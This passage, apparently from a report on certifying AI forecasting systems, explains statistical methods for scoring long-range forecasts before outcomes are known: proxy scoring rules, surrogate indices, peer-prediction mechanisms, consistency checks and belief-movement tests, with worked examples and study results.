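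Some more recent human forecasts could serve as benchmarks. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 onwards could be used to test the earliest TiMaGPT models, though mostly at horizons of under a year. The forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock collected in 1997 cover 25 years. The earliest ChronoGPT model's training data ends in 1999, which is too late, because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were two of the three countries that decided the nuclear results. A developer could train a model on data that ends at the start of 1997, ask it the same questions, and immediately compare its accuracy with that of people who didn't know what would happen.

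## Scoring before the outcome is known

The certifier can test the system the foundation wants to buy, rather than a separate model trained on old text, by asking it ten-year questions now and scoring the answers in a few years against a substitute for the outcome. This is called *proxy resolution*. The substitute can be a later forecast, an early indicator or the reports of other forecasters. A good substitute could give the foundation a verdict on ten-year questions by the early 2030s, using fewer questions than real outcomes would require. But if the substitute is bad, adding questions only makes a wrong verdict look more certain.

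### Later forecasts

Suppose the AI system and the human panel both forecast in January 2027 whether colds will halve by 2040. In 2032, the certifier asks the same question of a new group, who have five more years of information, and scores both original forecasts against the new group's forecast, m.

Say the system states the true probability p and the panel is off by d. The panel's score minus the system's is then

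(p + d − m)² − (p − m)² = d² + 2d(p − m).

This is the earlier formula for the paired score difference, with m in place of the outcome. If m averages p, the last term averages zero, and the system's expected lead is d², the same as against real outcomes. The expected leads also match when the system isn't exactly right. If it forecasts a and the panel forecasts b, the expected lead is (b − p)² − (a − p)² whether they are scored against m or the outcome. A later forecast therefore ranks two forecasters correctly in expectation if it is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value, given everything knowable today, equals the true probability.

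Good forecasts are unbiased, meaning that a forecaster who uses all the available information doesn't expect to revise them up or down on average. Any change the forecaster expects should already be in today's forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a *martingale*. For example, suppose an event has a 30% chance today. News next year has a one-in-four chance of raising that to 60%, and otherwise it falls to 20%. The average of next year's forecasts is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, which is 30% again.

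Later forecasts also vary less by chance than outcomes, because an outcome jumps to 0 or 1 and a forecast usually moves less. The variance of the paired difference falls from 4d²p(1 − p) to 4d²Var(m). In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.21 and Var(m) is 0.03. If the panel is always off by ten points, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power requires about 520 outcomes or about 75 later forecasts.

This saving depends on an assumption. The variance of an outcome has two parts:

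p(1 − p) = Var(m) + average of m(1 − m).

The first part is what forecasters learn by the later date, and the second is what they still don't know. A certifier who scores against m drops the second part by assuming that the later forecasters are right on average. If those forecasters learned nothing new, Var(m) would be zero and one question would seem to be enough, even though the certifier would only have compared two opinions with a third and checked none of them against the outcome.

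Suppose m is biased and averages p + b. The system's expected lead becomes

d² − 2db = d(d − 2b),

which is negative if the later forecast lies, on average, more than halfway from the truth to the panel's forecast. Over many questions, what matters is the average of db. The later forecasters can make large errors without affecting the verdict, provided these are unrelated to the disagreements between the system and the panel. Errors that they share with the panel do affect it, and asking more questions doesn't remove them.

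Long-range market prices understate probabilities because the payout is delayed. At 4% interest, a contract that pays $1 in fourteen years is worth only 58 cents today, even if the event is certain. The certifier can mostly correct for this by dividing the price of "yes" by the combined price of "yes" and "no".

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) developed the theory of scoring forecasts against a proxy for the outcome and tested it on data from the Good Judgment Project. They proved that squared distance from a proxy is a strictly proper score exactly when the proxy is unbiased. The real outcome is a special case of an unbiased proxy, one that is always 0 or 1.

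Their proxy didn't require waiting. They averaged the forecasts people made in the first week of each question, then pushed the average towards 0 or 1 because an average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious. In their example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and two people each see a different flip. Anyone who sees heads should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. If both see heads, the combined evidence justifies 76%, but the average of their forecasts is still 68%.

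Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on data from 426 forecasters and 98 questions. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters, they used the proxy on up to 30 questions to pick the better one, then checked whether that forecaster also scored better against real outcomes on 30 other questions. With 30 questions, the proxy's pick matched the winner 65% of the time. Picks based on another 30 real outcomes matched only 71% of the time, because outcomes also involve luck. If scoring on 30 real outcomes identifies the truly better forecaster with probability c, two such sets give the same result with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 71% agreement implies that c is about 82%. By the same reasoning, the proxy identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time. It slightly outperformed real outcomes with four questions or fewer, as its lower variance would suggest, but did worse with more questions,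 probably because of bias.

### Early indicators

The later forecast can also come from a statistical model that uses early indicators, such as vaccine trial results or infection rates in schools in 2032. Economists use a method of this kind to estimate the long-run effects of social programmes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results S into a prediction of a long-term result Y:

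index = E[Y | S].

They estimate this relationship from older data that contain both S and Y. They then calculate the average index for people in a new programme and for a control group. The difference between the two averages is the estimated long-run effect.

The method requires that the programme affect the long-term result only through the short-term indicators. Once the analyst knows a person's short-term results, knowing whether that person took part must not improve the prediction of the long-term result. The relationship between short-term and long-term results must also be the same in the old data and the new.

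Suppose a programme would cut colds by 20% by 2040. Eight points of the cut come from better ventilation, which has already lowered infection rates by 2032, and the other twelve come from a vaccine that arrives later. An index based on infection rates in 2032 would put the cut at 8%. Scored against this index, a forecaster who said 10% would beat one who correctly said 20%.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. Employment data from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from long-run data. Matching that precision with the long-run data would take about 2.4 times as many participants. In *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects Without Long-Term Outcome Data* (2020), David Rhys Bernard tried the method on a Colombian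 programme that paid families to keep children in school. The method predicted effects well over five years but poorly over ten, for which fewer suitable indicators were available.

There are no comparable old data for colds. Even good records from decades without an effective vaccine couldn't show how early indicators relate to later infections once a vaccine exists. Early indicators are more promising for questions about slow processes that statisticians have measured for a long time, such as population ageing.

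### Other forecasters' reports

If there are no good indicators and the certifier can't wait for later forecasts, it can only score a forecaster against other people's current forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If you expect the other group to be capable and honest, your best guess of their median is your own best guess of the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose the method for long-range questions.

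Honest effort is an *equilibrium* here, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to do something else. But there are also lazy equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They would earn the same prize by all saying 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. The lazy equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

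Private information is another problem, because someone who has read an important article in an obscure language scores best by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the person who finds it still has to convince about half the team before the median changes much.

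The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. They promised some participants prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes and others prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group expected prizes by lottery. On a standardised measure of error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the outcome group did somewhat better than the panel group (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03).

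So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do, at least over a few weeks. But the experiment compared the accuracy of whole groups, so it doesn't show whether the score ranks individual forecasters correctly, which a certifier needs to know. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate that a panel on an unresolvable question would lack.

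In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83 for 2020. Of 19 people who answered a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent picks an answer and also estimates what share of the others will pick each one. The main part of the score for an answer is

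ln(share who gave it / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average. If 30% of respondents say that colds will halve and people predicted 15%, each of those respondents scores 0.69. If the other 70% say no and people predicted 85%, they score −0.19. Honesty pays because people who hold a view reasonably treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the average respondent does. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same prior beliefs and whose information is independent once one knows the truth. If everybody gives the same answer and predicts that everybody will, they all score zero.

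Surrogate scoring rules start from a proxy verdict of yes or no that is sometimes wrong, and correct for its mistakes. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted the idea from machine learning with mislabelled data. Let e<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the verdict is "no" when the event happens, and e<sub>0</sub> the chance that it is "yes" when the event doesn't. Let L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>0</sub> be the forecaster's Brier scores in the two cases. The certifier then assigns the score

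[(1 − e<sub>0</sub>)L<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>L<sub>0</sub>]/(1 − e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>) after a "yes",

[(1 − e<sub>1</sub>)L<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>0</sub>L<sub>1</sub>]/(1 − e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>) after a "no".

Suppose both error rates are 20% and the forecast is 70%. The corrected score is −0.04 after a "yes" and 0.62 after a "no". If the event happens, "yes" comes up 80% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.09, which is the forecast's Brier score on the real outcome. The correction adds noise, so at even odds this contest needs about 2.8 times as many questions as one scored on real outcomes.

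The certifier has to know the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the technique to forecasts of whether scientific studies will replicate, describes finding such a proxy as the remaining challenge. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, estimate the rates from the forecasters' own reports. If several people make mistakes independently, the certifier can work out how often they are wrong from the pattern of their agreement over many similar questions, as long as the certifier knows which outcome is more common. Honesty is then each person's best strategy whatever the others do, provided each keeps the same strategy across all questions. If all of them always give the same answer, the two error rates add up to one and the formula divides by zero.

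Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters answer one after another, with all earlier forecasts visible. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser then pays people for moving the forecast towards the final one. Someone who moves it from q<sub>0</sub> to q, in a market that ends at r, receives

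r ln(q/q<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)].

If you raise the forecast from 20% to 50% and the market ends at 45%, you gain 0.15. If later forecasters ignore you and the market ends at 20%, you lose 0.19. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

The honesty proof relies on the martingale property. If you report your true belief and later forecasters believe you, you expect the final forecast to equal yours on average. You might still be tempted to exaggerate, because a more certain final forecast pays better. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this temptation disappears when enough people with independent information forecast after you. Their proof also assumes that everyone is rational and shares the same prior beliefs. Everyone repeating the current forecast is also an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty because nobody earns anything from the scoring formula.

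*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) does not test its design on people. The nearest real case it describes is an ordinary prediction market on whether studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replication outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so it provides no evidence about how people trade when they know the market will settle at its final prices.

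Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people paid for matching their peers settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

Peer-based scores seem to identify good members of a crowd. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters by such scores in 14 datasets, kept roughly the top tenth, and averaged their forecasts. With each of the five peer-based scores they used, this average was consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. Liu and colleagues report that surrogate scores tracked real accuracy better than other peer-based scores did. A certifier needs scores that encourage honest forecasts and also match quality in the contest actually held, not just on average over imagined repetitions. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*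 (2021) calls this second property measurement integrity.

### The penalty for exceeding the panel

Suppose events of some type have a true chance of 50% and the human panel gives them 20%. The AI system forecasts 50%, and a rival copies the panel. Against real outcomes, the system's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the copier's is 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34, so the system wins by 0.09. Against the panel's forecast, the copier scores a perfect 0 and the system scores 0.09, so the copier wins by the same margin.

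This proxy is the human judges' forecast, so scoring against it has the same problem as using human judges. Karger and colleagues cite a proof by Waggoner and Chen (2014) that paying people to agree elicits only what is common knowledge among them.

The COVID-19 study shows how large the penalty could be. In August 2020, its forecasters gave a median of about 110,000 US deaths for 2021. By late September 2021, deaths that year had already reached almost 317,000. Anyone who had correctly forecast more than 300,000 would have scored very badly against these experienced forecasters, even though the two teams had largely agreed on how to rank the policies.

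A panel that forecasts later can avoid the problem if it has learned enough. If its forecast has moved a share λ of the way from 20% to the true 50%, the system's expected lead over the copier is 0.09 × (2λ − 1), which is positive only when the panel has moved more than halfway.

| Share of the gap closed | Later panel's average forecast | System's apparent lead | System's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
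| None | 20% | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| A quarter | 27.5% | −0.045 | 0.09 |
| Half | 35% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Three quarters | 42.5% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| All | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The better forecaster wins only if the later panel closes more than half the gap, and the proxy understates its lead until the panel closes the whole gap. A system that beats the human panel under a proxy that favours that panel has therefore passed a harder test than necessary. If it loses, it may still be the better forecaster.

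How quickly the gap closes depends on why the original panel was wrong. Events will supply any information it lacked, but if its method was at fault, a new panel that uses the same method may repeat the mistake. Top forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, so a 2032 panel's forecasts might be a poor proxy for the outcomes of questions that depend on it.

The certifier also has to decide whether to show the later panel the system's forecast and reasons. A panel that sees them may move towards the system's forecast because the argument is well written. Hiding the original forecasts seems safer for certification, but it means waiting longer, because only events can then correct the panel's views. A developer could still train its system to predict expert opinion in 2032 instead of what will happen by 2040.

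Self-resolving markets depend on persuasion even more, because the system's forecast can score well only if later forecasters believe it. In the mathematical model they do believe it, because everyone assumes that earlier forecasts were honest and knows how to interpret them. But real people who see an unexplained 50% after a long run of 20% forecasts might reasonably ignore it.

The truth serum can favor a minority answer, but only if more people give that answer than people expect. It therefore does little to help a single system with an insight that nobody else has.

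Surrogate scoring can remove the penalty completely if the certifier knows the panel's error rates. Suppose the panel gives yes-or-no verdicts on these events and never says "yes" wrongly, but misses 60% of the events that happen, so it says "yes" 20% of the time. With the right correction, the copier's expected score is 0.34 and the system's is 0.25, the same scores they would expect from real outcomes. But if everyone on the panel misses the same events, a certifier who estimates error rates from their agreement will conclude that they make no mistakes. The copier's expected score then falls to 0.16, which is better than the system's.

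In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a language model's answers by how much they help a second model predict the answers of other models. The predicting model can be far weaker than the models it helps to evaluate, and they found that the method became more resistant to deception as that gap widened. This is encouraging for evaluating a superhuman forecaster, but an answer can help predict what other models will say without being true. If several systems learned the same mistaken view of a war from the same text, each one's forecast would help predict the others'.

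Scoring forecasters on early indicators avoids penalizing them for disagreeing with experts, to the extent that the indicators are measurements and not opinions. If infections fall, a forecaster who predicted the fall gets credit even if every expert was surprised. But deciding which indicators matter for 2040 still relies on expert opinion.

### Validating a proxy

Before relying on a proxy for ten-year questions, a certifier can test it on questions that resolve sooner. For instance, the system and the panel could answer two-year questions, a new panel could answer them a year later, and the certifier could then wait for the outcomes. If the system says a, the panel says b, the later forecast is m and the outcome is x, then

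lead under the proxy − lead under the outcome = 2(b − a)(x − m).

The average of this quantity over many questions estimates how much the proxy distorts the comparison between the two forecasters. It measures the errors that affect this comparison, which are those related to the forecasters' disagreement. A calibration chart for the later panel could easily miss these errors.

Validating the proxy takes many resolved questions, because comparing it with actual outcomes brings back the luck that the proxy removed. In the earlier example, the chance is 30% now and will be 60% or 20% next year. If the forecasts are ten points apart and the proxy is unbiased, it takes about 445 resolved questions to show that the proxy doesn't inflate the system's lead by 0.01 or more, nearly as many as the 520 needed to compare the forecasters directly. The certifier therefore benefits only if the result also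 holds for slow questions, which would otherwise take a decade or more to score. This is again an assumption about long horizons, but it concerns the proxy instead of the forecasters.

The validation must also include a forecaster known to be better than the people who supply the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues' 73% success rate doesn't cover this case, because their proxy was a crowd forecast and both people in each pair belonged to the crowd. Crowd averages usually beat most of their members, so the proxy was probably more accurate than nearly everyone it ranked.

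Old tournament data allow a harder test, in which superforecasters stand in for the AI system, ordinary forecasters stand in for the human panel, and a separate group of ordinary forecasters supplies the later forecasts. The certifier already knows from the outcomes that the superforecasters were better, and can check whether the proxy would have shown it. If the proxy treats the later forecasts as correct wherever the superforecasters disagree with them, the superforecasters will score worse than the panel.

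The certifier can repeat this with later forecasts made a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to resolution, and choose the earliest that give the right verdict. If only the three-quarter forecasts do, the proxy would give a verdict on a ten-year question just two and a half years before it resolves.

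## Checking forecasts against each other without any outcome

A certifier can already find some errors in forecasts for 2040, without an outcome or a proxy. Suppose an AI system gives a 9% chance that colds will halve at some point before 2035, and a 7% chance that they will halve at some point before 2040. If colds halve before 2035, they have also halved before 2040, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. A *consistency check* tests whether a forecaster's probabilities for related questions, or at different times, fit together.

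### Contradictions

Most checks follow from the rules of probability. In the table, A means that a cold vaccine is approved before 2035, and B means that the number of colds halves before 2040.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | A 60%, not-A 50% |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A alone or B alone | A 20%, "A and B" 25% |
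| Conditional probability | A × (B given A) = "A and B" | A 20%, B given A 30%, "A and B" 15% |
| Expected evidence | B = A × (B given A) + not-A × (B given not-A) | A 20%, B given A 30%, B given not-A 2%, B 25% |
| Later deadline | More time can't lower the chance | Colds halve before 2035 9%, before 2040 7% |

If a panel gave the answers in the "expected evidence" row, its 25% for colds would contradict its other three answers, which imply 7.6%. The panel could lower the 25% or raise one of the others, but the check doesn't show which change is right.

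A bettor who treats contradictory forecasts as fair prices will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. At the 60% and 50% in the first row, the bettor pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if regulators approve the vaccine, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.10 to get $1 back and loses 10 cents. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

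The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the forecaster's error. If the true chance of approval is q, the two squared errors add up to

(0.6 − q)² + (0.5 − (1 − q))²,

which is smallest at q = 55%, where it equals 0.005. So the two forecasts have an expected Brier score at least 0.0025 worse, on average, than the true probabilities would. If the sum misses 100% by g, the loss is at least g²/4. A gap of 20 points therefore proves a loss of at least 0.01, the margin in the foundation's claim. But that is a loss relative to the truth. The human panel could be even further from the truth, and its forecasts might contradict one another too.

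### Superhuman chess with elementary mistakes

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking an AI system's answers against each other when no human can grade them. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who is winning if it has no pawns and neither side can castle. When the researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 such boards, the program's ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

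Leela plays better than every human and still contradicts itself, so a single contradiction is not enough reason to withhold a certificate. A certifier should instead consider how often contradictions occur and how large they are.

Fluri and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. Some asked what the men's 100-metre world record would be in a series of years up to 2040, and the record can't get slower over time. The table gives the share of "strong" violations, meaning those scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

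| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Same question, reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Later years | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. The last column shows that the instruction nearly eliminated strong negation failures, but results on the other two checks got slightly worse. Passing one check therefore does not guarantee passing the rest, which matters for certifiers because they can test only a limited number of rules.

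### Putting a price on inconsistency

Each check in that study had its own formula, so nobody could add up or compare results across checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced two measures that work across different checks and applied them to ten.

Their basic questions came from forecasting platforms, news articles and a language model. GPT-4o turned these into related sets, for example by negating a question or joining two into one. Random pairs would have produced meaningless questions, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets whose resolution rules didn't have the intended logical relationship. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

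The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. It assumes a market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities and pays traders by the same log-score formula as a self-resolving market, with the real outcome in place of the final forecast. For an event at a and its negation at b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

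With forecasts of 60% and 50%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, and the trader earns it by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057 because the log score heavily penalizes small errors near 0%. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

The *frequentist metric* allows for honest noise. It imagines a forecaster that runs an accurate simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Its forecasts would contradict one another slightly by chance, so the metric divides each contradiction by a measure of that chance variation. For negation it is

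|a + b − 1|/√[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001],

and a value above 0.129 counts as a failure, since the simulating forecaster would exceed it only about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 60% and 50% score 0.143 and fail, while 59% and 50% score 0.128 and just pass.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions by the arbitrage metric.

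### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues also compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. The table shows some of the correlations for the arbitrage metric. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
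| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist metric, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the relationship exists because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so consistency predicted accuracy only somewhat better than an exam unrelated to forecasting.

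The sample was also small, with at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Even if all 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the interval for the 0.49 correlation would include zero. If consistency and accuracy are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.62 means that the more consistent of two random forecasters is also more accurate about 71% of the time. That is close to the 73% estimated earlier for a crowd forecast used as a proxy.

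In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship with 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They divided the next day's possible share returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. They repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs and calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked across all 14 events. In one case, the forecasts for two neighbouring ranges were 40% and 38.33%, but the forecast for the two combined was 81.67%. A trader could have guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar by betting on all three.

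Average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Several of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could distort their accuracy scores. Consistency also separated the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing significantly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. This makes consistency a tempting measure of skill, because a certifier needs far fewer questions to get a clear ranking.

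Accuracy and consistency are related partly because noise harms both. Suppose a forecaster adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance s² to the true probability on each question. Its expected Brier score rises by s², and the squared gap in a negation check averages 2s². But if a forecaster overestimates the chance of a vaccine by ten points and underestimates the chance of no vaccine by ten, the errors cancel and the forecasts pass the check. Consistency checks therefore detect noise much better than stable false beliefs. The relationship probably weakens among the best forecasters, whom a certifier has to compare, because their forecasts contain less noise.

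### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing contradictions should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program wrote related questions, obtained forecasts for them, and replaced the original forecast with the price the imaginary trader would have set. Repeating the procedure made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it enforced, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

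Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can guarantee a lower combined error and still make one of them worse. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, then changes these to 55% and 45%. The sum of the two squared errors falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But the client asked only about the event, and if its true chance is 60%, the original forecast was exactly right and the change made it worse.

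In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and added about six related questions to each. The squared negation gap averaged 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 points, so contradictions were still common in a much newer model. The table shows how each repair changed the Brier score on the original questions, where a decrease is an improvement, and the last column shows how it changed violations among forecasts that should add up to 100%.

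| Repair | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |

GPT-5.1's reconciled forecasts were perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate than the originals. The two versions in the last two rows didn't differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.70), but the one trained without the penalty had more than three times as many violations left. A certifier who ranked them by consistency would have inferred a large difference in quality without support from the outcomes. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading the reasoning behind the forecasts, not from comparing related questions.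 When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. When they instead trained the model on the reasoning from ten runs of the same question, with no related questions, the score improved by 8.9%, not significantly different from the full method's 9.3%.

### Questions for 2028

Consistency checks take no longer for distant questions than for near ones. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. The questions in one set are whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen.

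*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used these checks on a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on conjunctions, but the model got worse on negation. The overall improvement was only 4% by the frequentist metric.

Andrews and Sarkar tested longer horizons by asking GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The guaranteed profit was 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 cents per dollar, compared with 0.21 cents for the next day. The long-range forecasts were less consistent than the next-day ones, but those at ten years were no worse than those at two. Longer wording may account for some of the difference, since the long-range questions also included an instruction to assume the company would still be listed.

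Nobody has measured whether consistency correlates with accuracy at these horizons. The accuracy scores in the 2024 study came from questions that resolved within months, and those in the stock study from the next day's returns. Once the 2028 questions resolve, researchers can check whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate four years ahead, if someone kept their forecasts. Until then, a certifier who uses consistency as evidence about 2040 has to assume that a relationship measured over days and months also holds over more than a decade.

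### Revisions over time

A certifier can also compare a forecaster's answers to the same question at different times. Good forecasts have no predictable drift, as the last section explained. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a further test from how much forecasts move. It defines *movement* as the sum of squared changes in a forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p). For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

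The proof starts with a single step. If the next forecast p′ equals the current forecast p on average, then the average of (p′ − p)² is the average of p′² minus p². The average of p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′) is the same, because p and the average of p′ cancel. Adding up the steps proves the result for a whole series of forecasts.

Suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, and then to 100% when the event happens. Its movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.61, while its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. The movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.36, which looks like overreaction.

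But a forecaster who makes no mistakes can produce this path. Suppose the first piece of news moves the correct probability to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. From 80%, it goes to 100% two-thirds of the time and otherwise to 40%, after which the event happens 40% of the time. Among the paths that start by rising to 80%:

| Path | Frequency | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80%, 100% | 66.7% | 0.13 |
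| 50%, 80%, 40%, 0% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 50%, 80%, 40%, 100% | 13.3% | 0.61 |

The average movement is exactly 0.25. The path that looks suspicious is just an unlucky one, and it occurs one time in fifteen, counting the half of cases that start by falling to 20%.

A test therefore needs many series of forecasts. In this example, the difference between movement and reduction has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If a forecaster's movement is 20% (0.05) too high, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 80 independent series. If it is 10% too high, the test needs about 320. As with ordinary questions, several series about the same war count for less than the same number of independent ones. The certifier also has to choose the series before seeing which ones moved a lot.

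The test doesn't require the questions to resolve, because the equality holds at every step. But forecasts on slow questions move little. In the last section's example, a forecast of 30% goes to 60% a quarter of the time and otherwise to 20%, which gives an average movement of 0.03. Detecting movement that is 20% too high after that one revision takes about 820 forecast series.

The direction of a failure is informative. The excess movement equals the sum, over all revisions from p to p′, of

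(2p − 1)(p − p′).

Each term is positive when a forecast moves towards 50%. Too much movement therefore means the earlier forecasts were too extreme, and too little means they were too cautious.

Language models can also fail because their answers vary from run to run. If the standard deviation between runs is three percentage points, each revision adds 0.0018 to the expected movement. Monthly forecasts over five years would add about 0.11, more than three times the genuine movement in the example above. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and so does leaving the forecast unchanged.

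### Coherent and ignorant

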